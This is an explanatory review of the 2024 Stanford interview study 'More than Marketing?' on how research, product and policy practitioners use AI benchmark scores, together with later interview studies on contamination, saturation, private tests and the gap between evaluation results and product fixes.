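# "More than Marketing?": the 2024 Stanford interview study of how practitioners use AI benchmarks

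## How the study was done and who was interviewed

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that a community shares to compare AI models. Companies often include benchmark scores in launch announcements as evidence that their model is better than a rival's. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners to find out whether the scores also help people who have to choose a model, release one or write policy about one. The practitioners worked in research, product or policy, and had either used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. The paper reports that all of them used scores to compare models, but that those in product and policy rarely found a score sufficient for a decision.

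### What the terms mean

The study takes its definition of a benchmark from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), a critique of the habit of treating a few popular tests as measures of general ability. Under this definition, a benchmark combines a dataset, which always includes test data and sometimes training data, with a metric, which summarizes many individual successes and failures as a single number. Together they represent a task or ability, and a community of researchers must have adopted them as a shared way to compare methods. In speech recognition, for example, the dataset is a collection of recordings, the metric is word error rate (roughly, how many words a system gets wrong), and the task is turning speech into text. Hardy and colleagues leave out the words about test and training data when they quote the definition,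 but the omission changes little.

The requirement of a community is harder to apply, because many of the interviewees were building tests for their own organisation's use, and such internal benchmarks usually stay unpublished. Strictly, they fall outside the definition, but Hardy and colleagues still count them as benchmarks. Excluding them would have been hard to justify, since the data contain 33 passages about internal benchmarks and 34 about external ones. A looser definition from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, fits the interviews better because it requires only a standardised test, usually with a fixed set of problems and a scoring method.

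Raji and colleagues trace benchmarks to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to see which machine suited them. By 1976, the US government was using libraries of mock programs in its purchasing. Language researchers took up a similar approach in the 1980s, with sponsorship from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and data from IBM. This let them test an idea every hour instead of waiting for results that came twice a year.

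Developers today have commercial reasons to advertise scores, since the market is crowded and a shared test gives them a simple way to claim an advantage. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), press releases and company blogs have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where developers establish what their models can do.

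People can read a benchmark score as relative, showing that one model or version is better than another, or as absolute, showing that a model is good enough, or safe enough, for a given use. Most disagreement about benchmarks arises from which reading people have in mind. Koyejo, one of the study's authors, likens the relative reading to a compass and the absolute reading to a certificate in the essay *Compass and certificate*. Koyejo's best example is a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. The old scores were therefore still a good way to choose the best model, even though they overstated how accurate the models would be on the new test. Koyejo adds that the order can also change, for instance when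 some developers train their models towards the test more than others do.

A few more terms describe how a score can mislead. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure; a multiple-choice medical quiz may have little of it as a test of clinical skill. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, where they can end up by accident, so a correct answer may reflect memory. Gaming is raising a score without a matching gain in the underlying ability. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, gives a reason to expect gaming: once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure.

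Leaderboards and human evaluation are two other sources of evidence besides the scores a developer reports for its own models. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by benchmark scores or by people's votes between pairs of answers. In human evaluation, people try a model and judge its output, through anything from a few minutes of informal testing to structured review by experts.

### The authors and their questions

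Amelia Hardy and Anka Reuel, the first two of the paper's nine authors, contributed equally. Both were at Stanford University, as were Kiana Jafari Meimandi, Allie Griffith, Dylan Asmar, Sanmi Koyejo, Michael Bernstein and Mykel Kochenderfer. Lisa Soder was at interface, a European think tank on technology policy. The paper came out as a preprint on 7 December 2024. It then went to the ACM conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, and ACM IUI's *Conference Program* (2025) lists it in a session on the "Democratisation of AI" on Thursday 27 March.

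Several of the authors study benchmarks professionally. Hardy, Reuel and Kochenderfer had also worked on BetterBench, a 2024 audit of benchmark quality, and Reuel, Koyejo and Kochenderfer later contributed to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), a study of saturation. So the team knew the subject well and had probably formed views on it before the first interview.

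The study had three research questions: how people in different areas develop, assess and use benchmarks; what difficulties they meet in using and interpreting them; and how far benchmarks affect decisions and progress in research, product and policy. The paper's title loosely reflects the third question, which is also the hardest to settle through interviews.

### From recruitment to codes

The team selected some participants for their known expertise, approached others through professional networks, and posted invitations on LinkedIn and X. They also asked participants to recommend other people, a technique called snowball sampling, and made this request the last question in the interview guide.

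The team first ran three pilot interviews. They then discussed which questions had worked, which were unclear and which had brought up something unexpected, and reworded and reordered the interview guide. The main interviews took place in English over Zoom in September 2024, and the team scheduled 45 to 60 minutes for each. They were semi-structured, so the interviewer worked from a common list of questions but could follow up on whatever seemed promising.

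The interview guide moves from the participant's job to the purpose of benchmarks, how people select them, how well they work, their risks and rewards, and how to improve them. It includes a question about "notable differences" between a model's performance on benchmarks and in real applications and, near the end, one about the participant's "biggest pet peeves or complaints". Although the guide covers rewards, it has no question that invites praise as openly as this one invites complaints. It also has no direct question on saturation, contamination or gaming, so participants who brought these up did so in answer to broader questions, or perhaps to a follow-up. Their remarks on those subjects are therefore better evidence of what was already on their minds than their remarks on the gap between benchmarks and real use, which the interviewer had asked about.

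The transcribed recordings came to 141,702 words, or 517 pages, with individual interviews ranging from 3,932 to 10,926 words. The team extracted 521 passages, mostly single sentences, and analysed them using grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from the data instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand.

Researchers using grounded theory code their material, meaning they attach labels to pieces of text. In open coding, they break the material into small units and label each by topic. In axial coding, they look for connections between the labels. *Towards mHealth Systems for Support of Psychotherapeutic Practice*, an unrelated interview study of researchers and clinicians that used the same technique, describes looking for connections such as context, consequences and influencing factors. Hardy and colleagues ended up with 85 codes in 13 categories. For example,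 one code marks passages in which a benchmark exposed a model's weaknesses, and it is one of dozens in a category about use. More than one person did the coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Hardy and colleagues give no figure for how often the coders agreed.

In practice the analysis looks less bottom-up than the textbook description, because the categories follow the interview guide fairly closely. The guide has a question about whether participants use benchmarks to evaluate bias, performance or safety, and one category has exactly those three codes. It also has questions about where there are "enough" benchmarks and where there are too few, and there are codes for both. The team also used an existing theory of why people adopt new technology, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. In this theory, adoption depends on whether people expect a tool to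 do its job, how easy they find it, whether others who matter to them think they should use it, and whether they have the infrastructure to support it. None of this is improper, but it means that the themes partly reflect what the team chose to ask.

### The sample

The authors describe four groups of participants, with academic and industry researchers counted separately. Their table of participants merges these into a single research group:

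| Area | People | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3 | Two research scientists (one also a PhD student), a senior manager |
| Product | 8 | Chief technology officer, machine learning manager, software developer, research scientist, AI engineer, senior engineer, nurse, venture capitalist |
| Research | 8 | Four PhD students, an associate professor, a professor, an AI team lead, a research engineer |

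All 19 interviewees were in the United States. The table lists 16 as male, two as female and one as unspecified. "More than Marketing?" acknowledges that this skew limits how far its conclusions generalise.

The "product" group is broad, since it includes both a nurse and a venture capitalist. Two of the three people in the policy group are research scientists, and none of the three has a job title that suggests a regulator or legislator. The study's findings about policy come largely from people who do technical work on evaluation, and their views may differ from those of an official who has to draft a rule.

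The table labels the participants I-1 to I-19, but the text attributes a few quotations to an "R4" and an "R8", who are not in the table. These labels may be left over from an earlier numbering in which R stood for research. R4's remark is about medicine, so R4 could be I-14, the fourth researcher in the table, who worked on medical benchmarks, or I-4, the nurse. Readers can't be sure who said these things, though the findings don't depend on it.

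### What the design can support

Interviews like these can show that people use benchmarks in a certain way, how they do it and what they think it is for, but not how common it is. Even if only 40 per cent of people in AI policy held some view, three of them picked at random would all hold it about one time in sixteen. Hardy and colleagues did not pick at random. They used snowball sampling, which tends to reach people who know each other, and invitations on social media, which tend to reach people with something to say.

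The answers are also self-reports, since nobody watched the participants choose models. The authors acknowledge that people in interviews want to appear competent, and that a researcher's own perspective can influence the conversation. They do not say which way this would skew the results, but the interviews seem more likely to understate the influence of benchmark scores than to overstate it. Someone talking to a benchmark researcher from Stanford may be reluctant to admit having picked a model because it topped a leaderboard, and eager to mention careful testing afterwards. The authors recommend surveys and direct observation, which would both help here.

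The team deliberately included some people who had rejected benchmarks. It reports that they made up a much smaller part of the sample, but doesn't give a number. Their presence seems slightly inconsistent with the statement that all participants used benchmarks for relative comparison. Perhaps they still glanced at scores, or had used them in the past.

*More than Marketing?* lists in its appendix how many interview passages, not how many people, received each code. Ten passages are coded for a decision made directly on a benchmark result, and two for a result that had no influence. This doesn't show that more people relied on benchmarks than ignored them, because one engineer could have supplied all ten passages. The counts add up to 971 across 521 passages, an average of nearly two codes per passage. The longest interview had almost three times as many words as the shortest, so some interviewees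 had more opportunity to add to the counts.

One question in the interview guide asked each participant to rate, from 1 to 5, how helpful benchmarks were for their purposes. The ratings could have been compared between individuals, but the paper reports none of them.

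## What the nineteen practitioners said about benchmarks

Participants in research, product and policy all used benchmark scores to compare models. I-6, a machine learning manager, used them to compare a new version of a model with the previous one, or to see whether an added feature helped or hurt. I-15, a PhD student, used them to tell whether the work was heading in the right direction. Few also interpreted the scores in absolute terms. *More than Marketing?* reports that a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to qualify it.

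### Low scores counted for more than high ones

I-8, a research scientist in the product group, said that when a model scores lower than the previous version, colleagues ask why and go back through their changes. Sometimes they find a mistake, and sometimes they find that they pushed a technique too hard and have to undo it. If a release is close, someone works late to get another saved version of the model ready in time. I-18, a research engineer, said a very bad result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project.

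Low scores reasonably count for more than high ones if a benchmark tests something necessary but not sufficient. A model that fails simple questions about contracts is unlikely to be much use to a lawyer, but one that answers them correctly may still draft a bad contract. A regression is also easier to interpret than a high score. The team has changed only the model, so a large drop probably comes from something the team did. A high score could have other causes, such as an easy test or questions that the model saw in training.

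The published evidence for this pattern is fairly thin. I-8 and I-18 illustrate it well, but none of the study's codes separates decisions to stop from decisions to go ahead. I-7, a software developer, doesn't quite fit the pattern. He had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, only make minor code changes. If low scores often blocked launches, he might have seen it happen. Perhaps low scores matter mostly earlier, when a team can still fix the model or easily abandon it.

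### Is better good enough?

In research, a higher score could itself count as success. I-17, who led an AI team, said that an academic paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. I-15 said the goal in academia is to "just push the number higher", and that he couldn't do his job without benchmarks, because they let the whole community know that everyone is measuring the same thing. I-14, another PhD student, said that a public dataset also attracts technical people to a problem.

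This is a reasonable way to use a score. The claim that a new training method works better than an old one is relative, so a comparison on a shared test is the right kind of evidence for it. I-11 added the main condition, that the benchmark has to capture the problem people care about.

People in product and policy also had to judge whether the better model was good enough. I-1, a research scientist in policy, said that benchmarks meant to inform policy need to show what a model can do in absolute terms. I-8 got "very nervous" when colleagues said a model was ready to launch because of a benchmark, since nobody can know beforehand how people will use the model. He wanted test users and case studies, as with other products.

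I-10, a senior engineer, compared a benchmark score to body weight. Weighing yourself every week is useful, but comparing your weight with someone else's is a poor way to judge which of you is healthier. The analogy supports comparing two versions of one model but casts doubt on comparing models from different developers, as leaderboards do. This is stricter than the paper's own conclusion, because Hardy and colleagues treat both as relative comparison, and it would have helped to distinguish the two.

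### A legal benchmark, worked through

I-9, an AI engineer who was building benchmarks for industrial applications, gave a hypothetical example in which several models score between 70 and 80 per cent on a benchmark of legal performance. He asked whether that means they are doing very well, and whether people should rely on them now or wait until they get closer to 95 or 99 per cent. He added that if humans score 60 per cent, the models are doing well.

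The numbers are easier to compare as errors:

| | Correct answers | Errors per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, in I-9's example | 60% | 400 |
| Weakest model | 70% | 300 |
| Best model | 80% | 200 |
| A required score of 95% | 95% | 50 |

A law firm that has to pick one of these models has a reason to pick the one at 80 per cent, but it still doesn't know whether to use any of them. If its own lawyers would score 60 per cent on the same questions, the best model makes half as many errors as they do. If the firm needs 95 per cent, that model makes four times as many errors as the firm can accept, even if it does better than the lawyers.

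The firm can measure the human score by giving lawyers the test, but the required score depends on the consequences of an error and on who would catch it. A model that scores 80 per cent might be fine for first drafts that a lawyer checks line by line, while 95 per cent might be too low for advice that goes straight to a client. A human score of 60 per cent would also need checking, because the questions could be ambiguous or the answer key wrong.

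I-9 also said that a trend on a general benchmark may not hold for a user's specific task. For example, a firm that mostly reviews leases could find that the model that ranks first overall on a legal benchmark isn't the best at leases.

### Relevance to real use

The researchers coded 76 passages as describing problems with existing benchmarks, by far the most for any code. They coded 36 passages for risks and only 8 for rewards. The interview guide leaned towards complaints, which probably explains part of the gap.

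The main complaint was that public benchmarks test the wrong things. I-7 criticised MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. He told the interviewer to just read the questions, which he called "awful", and said that many were irrelevant and some were wrong. I-14, who researched medical benchmarks, had found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over well to clinical settings. A clinician has to work out what to ask and what matters, but a multiple-choice question already provides much of that information.

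I-8's company had its own policy on what its models may do, and even a well-built public safety benchmark can't test compliance with that policy. I-5, a chief technology officer, knew of no benchmark for the kinds of data his customers cared about. His company didn't build one, because the improvements it was looking for were often too subtle for an automatic test. Staff judged the output by hand instead.

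Speech recognition was the main exception. A participant who developed speech models, probably I-7, said that benchmarks were the only way to know whether a certain training technique was working. The metric is word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If a speaker says 100 words and the system gets three wrong, misses one and adds one, the rate is 5 per cent. This measures almost exactly what matters to someone who wants an accurate transcript.

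I-7 still didn't think the benchmark was enough. Ideally, he said, a speaker of each language would spend a couple of hours trying as hard as they could to make the model fail. Word error rate counts every word equally and covers only the recordings in the test, so a model with a good rate could still have trouble with an accent or with drug names.

Few tasks have such a natural metric, and participants who built benchmarks for other tasks relied on experts to supply one. I-1 argued that it is very hard to evaluate a task you can't do yourself. He had experts write the rubrics for grading answers and gave them a tool that showed how each change to a rubric affected the grades.

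### Saturation, gaming and contamination

I-1 wanted benchmarks on which today's models differ but which won't saturate soon, and suggested including tasks with a wide range of difficulty. A formula in a later working paper by Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, shows why this should help. They write a question's power to separate the leading models as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c. A question is therefore most informative when the best models can only just manage it, and worthless once z reaches 1. With a wide range of difficulty, some questions will still be near the peak after the models improve. The drawback is that many of the others will be too easy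 or too hard at any given time, and somebody has to pay for those too. The formula is an assumption of their model and not something they measured, but it matches what I-1 described.

I-2, also in policy, put more trust in informal testing by people. He called this "vibes-based evaluation" and valued it because a new type of model doesn't make it obsolete. He said he would be very surprised if many of today's benchmarks were still in use in five years. This is a good argument for keeping human evaluation, but informal testers may disagree, and their tests are hard to repeat. The testers in this study were mostly developers trying out their own models, and many participants said the expense of human annotation kept them from doing anything more thorough.

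I-8's team rarely reported a single number. One score often rises while another falls, and he expected developers to game any total he gave them. He brought up Goodhart's law himself, and admitted that the lack of a final number drove many of the developers "nuts". Their frustration is understandable, since somebody still has to weigh the scores against each other to decide whether to release the model, but reporting them separately at least makes the trade-off visible.

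I-9 dealt with contamination by keeping his datasets private. He also made sure the companies whose models he tested would not retain the data or train on it. The second precaution matters because testing a model over the internet means sending the questions to its provider.

### Did benchmarks decide anything?

I-7 said he had never seen a benchmark decide a launch, but besides the ten direct decisions, the team coded fourteen passages as decisions that a result influenced and only two as decisions where it had no influence.

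Separating the decisions by type resolves much of the conflict. Fourteen passages concern further training or fine-tuning after a benchmark result, seven concern choosing a model, and three concern whether to use a model for a particular purpose. Most of these are the everyday decisions that I-7 also described. But a few do concern whether to use a model, and I-8's nervousness suggests that people sometimes propose a launch on the strength of a benchmark. The interviews support the claim that participants in product and policy rarely thought a score sufficient, but not the stronger claim that scores have no effect on what gets released.

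"More than Marketing?" describes relative comparison as the most frequent use of benchmarks, but its counts are less clear on this too. Eighteen passages are about comparing two models and nine about tracking improvement, while nineteen are about finding out what a model can do and eight about identifying threats, so each pair totals 27. Some passages may carry several of these codes, and finding out what a model can do isn't the same as certifying it. Still, the counts suggest that participants wanted more from benchmarks than a ranking, even if they didn't often get it.

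### The technology-acceptance reading

Hardy and colleagues explain their findings with the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. The theory comes from Venkatesh and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of IT*, who compared eight earlier models using data on workers learning new software. The data suggested that the theory's four conditions don't all matter equally:

| Condition | What the worker believes | Effect in the 2003 data | Did public benchmarks meet it? |
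|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The tool will help me do my job better | Strongest predictor of intention to use, at every stage | Not in product and policy |
| Effort expectancy | The tool is easy to use | Matters just after training, then fades | Yes |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | Matters only where use is compulsory, and fades | Yes |
| Facilitating conditions | My organisation and its systems support the tool | Affects actual use more than intention | Yes |

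Public benchmarks are easy to run, come with supporting software and are widely accepted. I-13, a PhD student, said that people testing language models use MMLU and a few others "because everyone uses them". But participants in product and policy doubted that the scores would give them the information they needed. This doubt concerns performance expectancy, which has the strongest effect of the four conditions, so failing on it matters more than meeting the other three.

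The theory also helps explain the contrast with research, though *More than Marketing?* could develop this point further. Venkatesh and colleagues found that social pressure works where use is compulsory, and they link this to other people's power to reward or punish. Reviewers who reject papers without benchmark results have that power. A product manager choosing a model usually faces no such penalty and can ignore a score that seems unhelpful.

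Hardy and colleagues used the theory to predict that people would adopt benchmarks only if the benchmarks met all four conditions, yet every participant used them for comparison, including those who thought them inadequate. The prediction holds only if comparing models and approving one for release count as separate uses, with high performance expectancy for comparison and low for approval. The evidence for the other conditions is also uneven. The paper includes no quotes about how easy benchmarks are to use. Six passages mention choosing a benchmark because it was popular, but the researchers never applied their code for running one purely for its popularity, with no particular information in mind. The theory helps organise what people said, but the study doesn't really test it.

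### The recommendations and what they would cost

"More than Marketing?" mainly advises benchmark developers to start from who will use the results and for what. It recommends involving domain experts and users in choosing both the tasks and the metrics, and explaining how people should and should not interpret the scores. Participants also wanted realistic data, reproducible results and a human baseline. I-2 suggested comparing a model's ability with the time a person would need for a similar task. The paper adds that even an ideal benchmark would not remove the need for human evaluation.

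The interviews support making benchmarks closer to real use, but this may not produce a score that people can rely on alone. Participants in product and policy often found even internal benchmarks inadequate for major decisions. Those tests were closer to real use but still didn't fully match it.

Benchmarks are also expensive, and the people who build them get little credit. I-8's colleagues assumed that making a benchmark only meant coming up with a dataset, and asked "How hard can it be?" I-15 complained that conferences reject papers without benchmark results, but are also likely to reject a paper that offers a new benchmark and no new method. He saw no benefit to a PhD student in doing that work. This is a little too bleak, since NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has had a track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. But a student may well still think a new method is the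 safer project.

Companies have a similar problem. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark's producer receives only part of the value that a good benchmark creates for everyone. A producer who receives a fifth of that value will stop spending once another dollar would create less than five dollars of it. But a company that pays for an internal benchmark gets most of the benefit, which may be one reason so many participants were building tests for their own organisations.

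### Private tests and transparency

The paper's recommendation to use private data to prevent contamination is in tension with its recommendation to be transparent about what a benchmark covers and what it is for. If a company keeps its test entirely private, outsiders can't find bad questions, as I-7 did in MMLU just by reading it, or tell whether the company wrote a test that suits its own product. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, cite the Stanford study when they observe that organisations rarely share their internal evaluation tools or open them to outside scrutiny.

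Secrecy also solves less of the problem than I-9's approach might suggest. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of contamination, and a private test set deals with one. The exact number may not mean much, since outside coders who applied the paper's scheme agreed only weakly with each other. But however many kinds there are, the paper is right that some contamination depends on the particular test run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released.

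Truong, Wang and colleagues, including two of the study's authors, Reuel and Koyejo, later offered a partial answer in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

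I-9 could do something similar with a legal benchmark by publishing the types of task, the grading rubric and the scores of practising lawyers. Outsiders would then have a much better idea of what a score of 80 per cent meant. They would still have to take his word, or an independent auditor's, that the hidden questions were sound.

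## Later interviews with people who evaluate AI systems

The Stanford team interviewed 19 people in one country over one month, so it helps that other researchers have since asked other people similar questions. Most heard similar complaints. They also found a problem that better benchmarks wouldn't solve, and research fields where few people look at leaderboards.

### Older and larger studies

Distrust of automatic scores predates ChatGPT. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022), published six months before ChatGPT's release, reported on interviews with 18 people who built or studied text-generating systems and a survey of 61. Half of the survey respondents thought automatic metrics were a reliable way to assess such systems, while 71 per cent thought reading the output themselves was reliable. Even so, 85 per cent used automatic metrics always or often, and 54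 per cent thought it good practice to use as many as possible.

Some respondents used automatic metrics as a filter. Of those who had crowdworkers judge their models' text, 47 per cent always or often did so only after a model had scored well on the metrics. This looks like an early version of the 2024 finding that practitioners reject a model for a low score more readily than they accept one for a high score. But one interviewee warned that automatic metrics and human judges can give opposite results. When that happens, the team discards models that people would have preferred and never finds out, because nobody reads those models' output.

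*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) is a study of Microsoft teams that were adding language models to products. The researchers interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878, of whom 332 responded and 182 went on to the part about language models. In that part, 76.6 per cent reported manual effort in testing, and about half saw a significant gap between test metrics and metrics from live use. Every team interviewed released new features to a small group first, which is similar to what I-8 asked for in 2024, test users before a launch. Because fewer than 3 per cent of those emailed responded, the survey may have drawn mostly people who found testing troublesome.

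*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) misquotes the 76.6 per cent figure, which is the share of respondents who reported any manual testing, as the share of effort that teams spend on it. The paper's own interviews don't depend on the figure, and they are the closest later match to the Stanford study's product group.

### What product teams use instead

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who made products with language models. The products included a clinical transcription system, voice assistants for cars and a creative-writing tool. The interviewees' organisations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most used existing models over the internet and didn't train their own.

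Some interviewees consulted public leaderboards to narrow their initial choice of model. None reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite to evaluate a product, and one engineer called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts and 12 did informal checks. Thirteen tried automatic tests, but nobody had one they considered reliable enough.

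This fits the 2024 pattern, in which practitioners used scores to help begin a decision and relied on other evidence to settle it. Zhou and colleagues had worried that only 38 per cent of those who regularly read their systems' output did so by a formal method. In the newer paper, van der Maden and colleagues view informal checks more favourably. They argue that such checks are a necessary response to unpredictable systems, and that researchers should help people do them better. The designer of the creative-writing tool already did them quite carefully. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each answer sounded like a real person when read aloud, and entered marks in a huge spreadsheet. The marks were her own judgement, but she could compare them across prompts.

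*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of AI agents, had similar findings. Agents are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The study drew on 20 interview-based case studies and 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or pilot use. It reports that 74 per cent of these deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation and that 75 per cent of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because suitable ones were scarce and hard to create. Some of these teams may therefore have had no benchmark to use, like I-5's company in 2024, rather than having looked at one and rejected it, as I-7 did.

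Pan and colleagues also found that a newer model can break a working product, because the team has fitted its prompts and tests to the old model's behavior. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Teams can't see this risk on a leaderboard, which ranks models without the prompts and software that teams build around them.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82 per cent had tested models informally and 86 per cent had met a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. They then had AI models rewrite programming problems from two benchmarks to suit different kinds of user, and another AI model judged which of two answers each user would prefer. For a simulated beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in 9 per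 cent of comparisons on the original problems and 94 per cent on the personalised ones. Rewriting the problems without personalising them left the figure at 8 per cent. Because the judges were AI models, the exact numbers may reflect their preferences as much as those of real beginners. But the reversal is large, and it counts against the confidence in relative comparison that nearly everyone in the 2024 study expressed.

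### When a result doesn't lead to a fix

The most important addition to the 2024 findings is what van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Seventeen of their 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. They had the data and often knew that something was wrong, but they didn't know what to change.

Feedback can be hard to act on because it often describes an overall impression. A team building a training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this themselves, and they accepted that they had to do something about it. But they couldn't tell from her comment whether to rewrite the instructions, change the chatbot's persona or shorten its answers.

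Numbers can be just as unhelpful. A data scientist in content moderation reported an F₁ score because colleagues could understand a single number. F₁ combines precision (P), the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, with recall (R), the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

A system with 90 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall has the same F1 score, 0.64, as a system with the reverse. The first misses half of the bad posts, while half of the posts the second flags are harmless, so they need opposite fixes. This makes I-8's refusal in 2024 to give his developers a single total look more sensible.

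Separating precision from recall still wouldn't show which part of the product is at fault. A typical product combines a model with a prompt, settings and a retrieval system, which finds documents for the model to use. Another data scientist described using a separate set of tests to discover that the problem came from the combination of six such parts, not from the model itself.

This partly conflicts with the 2024 account, in which I-8's colleagues could sometimes trace a drop in score to their own mistake. They were building the model and had an earlier version to compare it with. A team that rents a model can't inspect or undo the provider's changes, and may be testing a first version with nothing to compare it to. Low scores are probably more useful to people who train models than to people who build on them.

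In other cases, teams had not decided how to act on a score. One researcher's team measured groundedness, meaning whether an answer is supported by the customer's own documents. When she asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The test was relevant to the product, but without an agreed minimum score, the team couldn't use it to make a decision. More realistic benchmarks, the main recommendation of *More than Marketing?*, would not have helped this team much.

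Van der Maden and colleagues suggest working out early how the product is likely to fail and what the team could adjust if it does. This takes little effort and would have helped with groundedness, at least if somebody had also set a minimum score. They also suggest changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect. That works well, but less so when the parts interact. With six parts and two options for each, there are 64 possible combinations, but changing one part at a time tests only six changes. A fault that goes away only when two parts change together could remain after all six tests.

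The count of 17 deserves some caution because the authors developed the concept while analysing the interviews, and it covers everything from uncertainty about the next step to a company releasing a system despite problems it knew about. Even so, the individual cases are specific enough to show that the problem is real.

### Researchers outside language processing

The 2024 paper treats research as one setting, where a better score is generally good enough. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) found more variety among eight computer science researchers: three in language processing, two in human-computer interaction, two in systems and privacy, and one in another field. Five of the eight had little or no prior awareness of leaderboards. Seven chose models mainly on peers' recommendations.

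All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models. Researchers in the other fields reported no such pressure. One explained that reviewers in human-computer interaction accept that the models in a paper are no longer the newest. Reviewers in systems and privacy look for formal proofs and guarantees. In 2024, I-17 said that a paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark. This probably applies to fields that develop models and methods rather than to computer science in general.

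The Stanford study could hardly have found this, because it was open only to people who had looked at a benchmark. People can also feel pressure to use benchmarks without being content with them. One researcher said reviewers sometimes asked why a study hadn't used larger models, even though a university lab couldn't afford to run them.

The "paradox" in the title is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still engaged with them. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that five of them had barely heard of leaderboards. The paper's chart also shows only three participants using leaderboards as a filter, and six who were sceptical, where the text says eight. The paradox seems well supported for the three who used rankings to limit their search, but the others may have done little more than discuss leaderboards with an interviewer.

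All eight also preferred leaderboards based on people's votes to those based on fixed tests. The interviewers had shown them examples of both kinds, so some of these preferences may have formed during the interviews. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use, and this preference seems firmer. A researcher who can't afford the top model has little use for a ranking that leaves out prices. Showing prices is not among the main recommendations of the 2024 paper.

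### Developers who don't use published benchmarks

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. Those in industry said they tested deployed systems with deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback, not with published benchmarks.

The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks either. One had put his on a public website and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether a company had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would soon learn any question he published, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date and expected to keep replacing them.

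These interviews add a possible reason for the shortage of good public benchmarks that the Stanford participants complained about. Users who find a benchmark inadequate tend to build their own test without telling the benchmark's developer, who then has neither the information nor the motivation to fix the public one. This is only a plausible account because it rests on five interviewees, but it matches what the Stanford participants described from a different perspective.

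The interviewers tried to keep the conversation on how the meaning of a concept such as hate speech changes over time, but the developers brought up contamination, saturation and Goodhart's law unprompted. As with the Stanford interviews, this is fairly good evidence that people who work with benchmarks already have these problems in mind.

### Experts disagree too

The 2024 study advised involving domain experts, but one of the five developers, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. His team held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring the experts closer to agreement. Another developer thought that benchmarks should record such disagreement, since people in different parts of the world have different ideas of what is safe. Her approach represents the experts' views more accurately,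 but makes it harder to say whether a model has passed.

Journalists had similar trouble. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, observed 23 participants at a one-day workshop in the United States, including reporters, editors, engineers, managers and several academics. Participants worked in groups of three or four on tasks such as summarising and fact-checking, and on values such as accuracy and transparency. Six researchers took notes instead of recording, so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules.

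Most participants who described how they tested AI tested it on the story they were working on, because they wanted to know whether a model could do that exact task. Even a simple task like summarising needed different measures depending on who would use the summary. Length and engagement mattered if it was for readers, while bias and the attribution of sources mattered more if a reporter would use it as background. Some participants thought lower accuracy was acceptable in a tool that only the newsroom used.

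They disagreed about what to build. Some wanted a shared journalism benchmark, which could help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model and put pressure on developers. Many preferred a "cookbook" of methods that each newsroom could adapt. The researchers then prototyped the cookbook, with three worked examples based on published investigations. Users can change the prompt or the models and see roughly what a run will cost.

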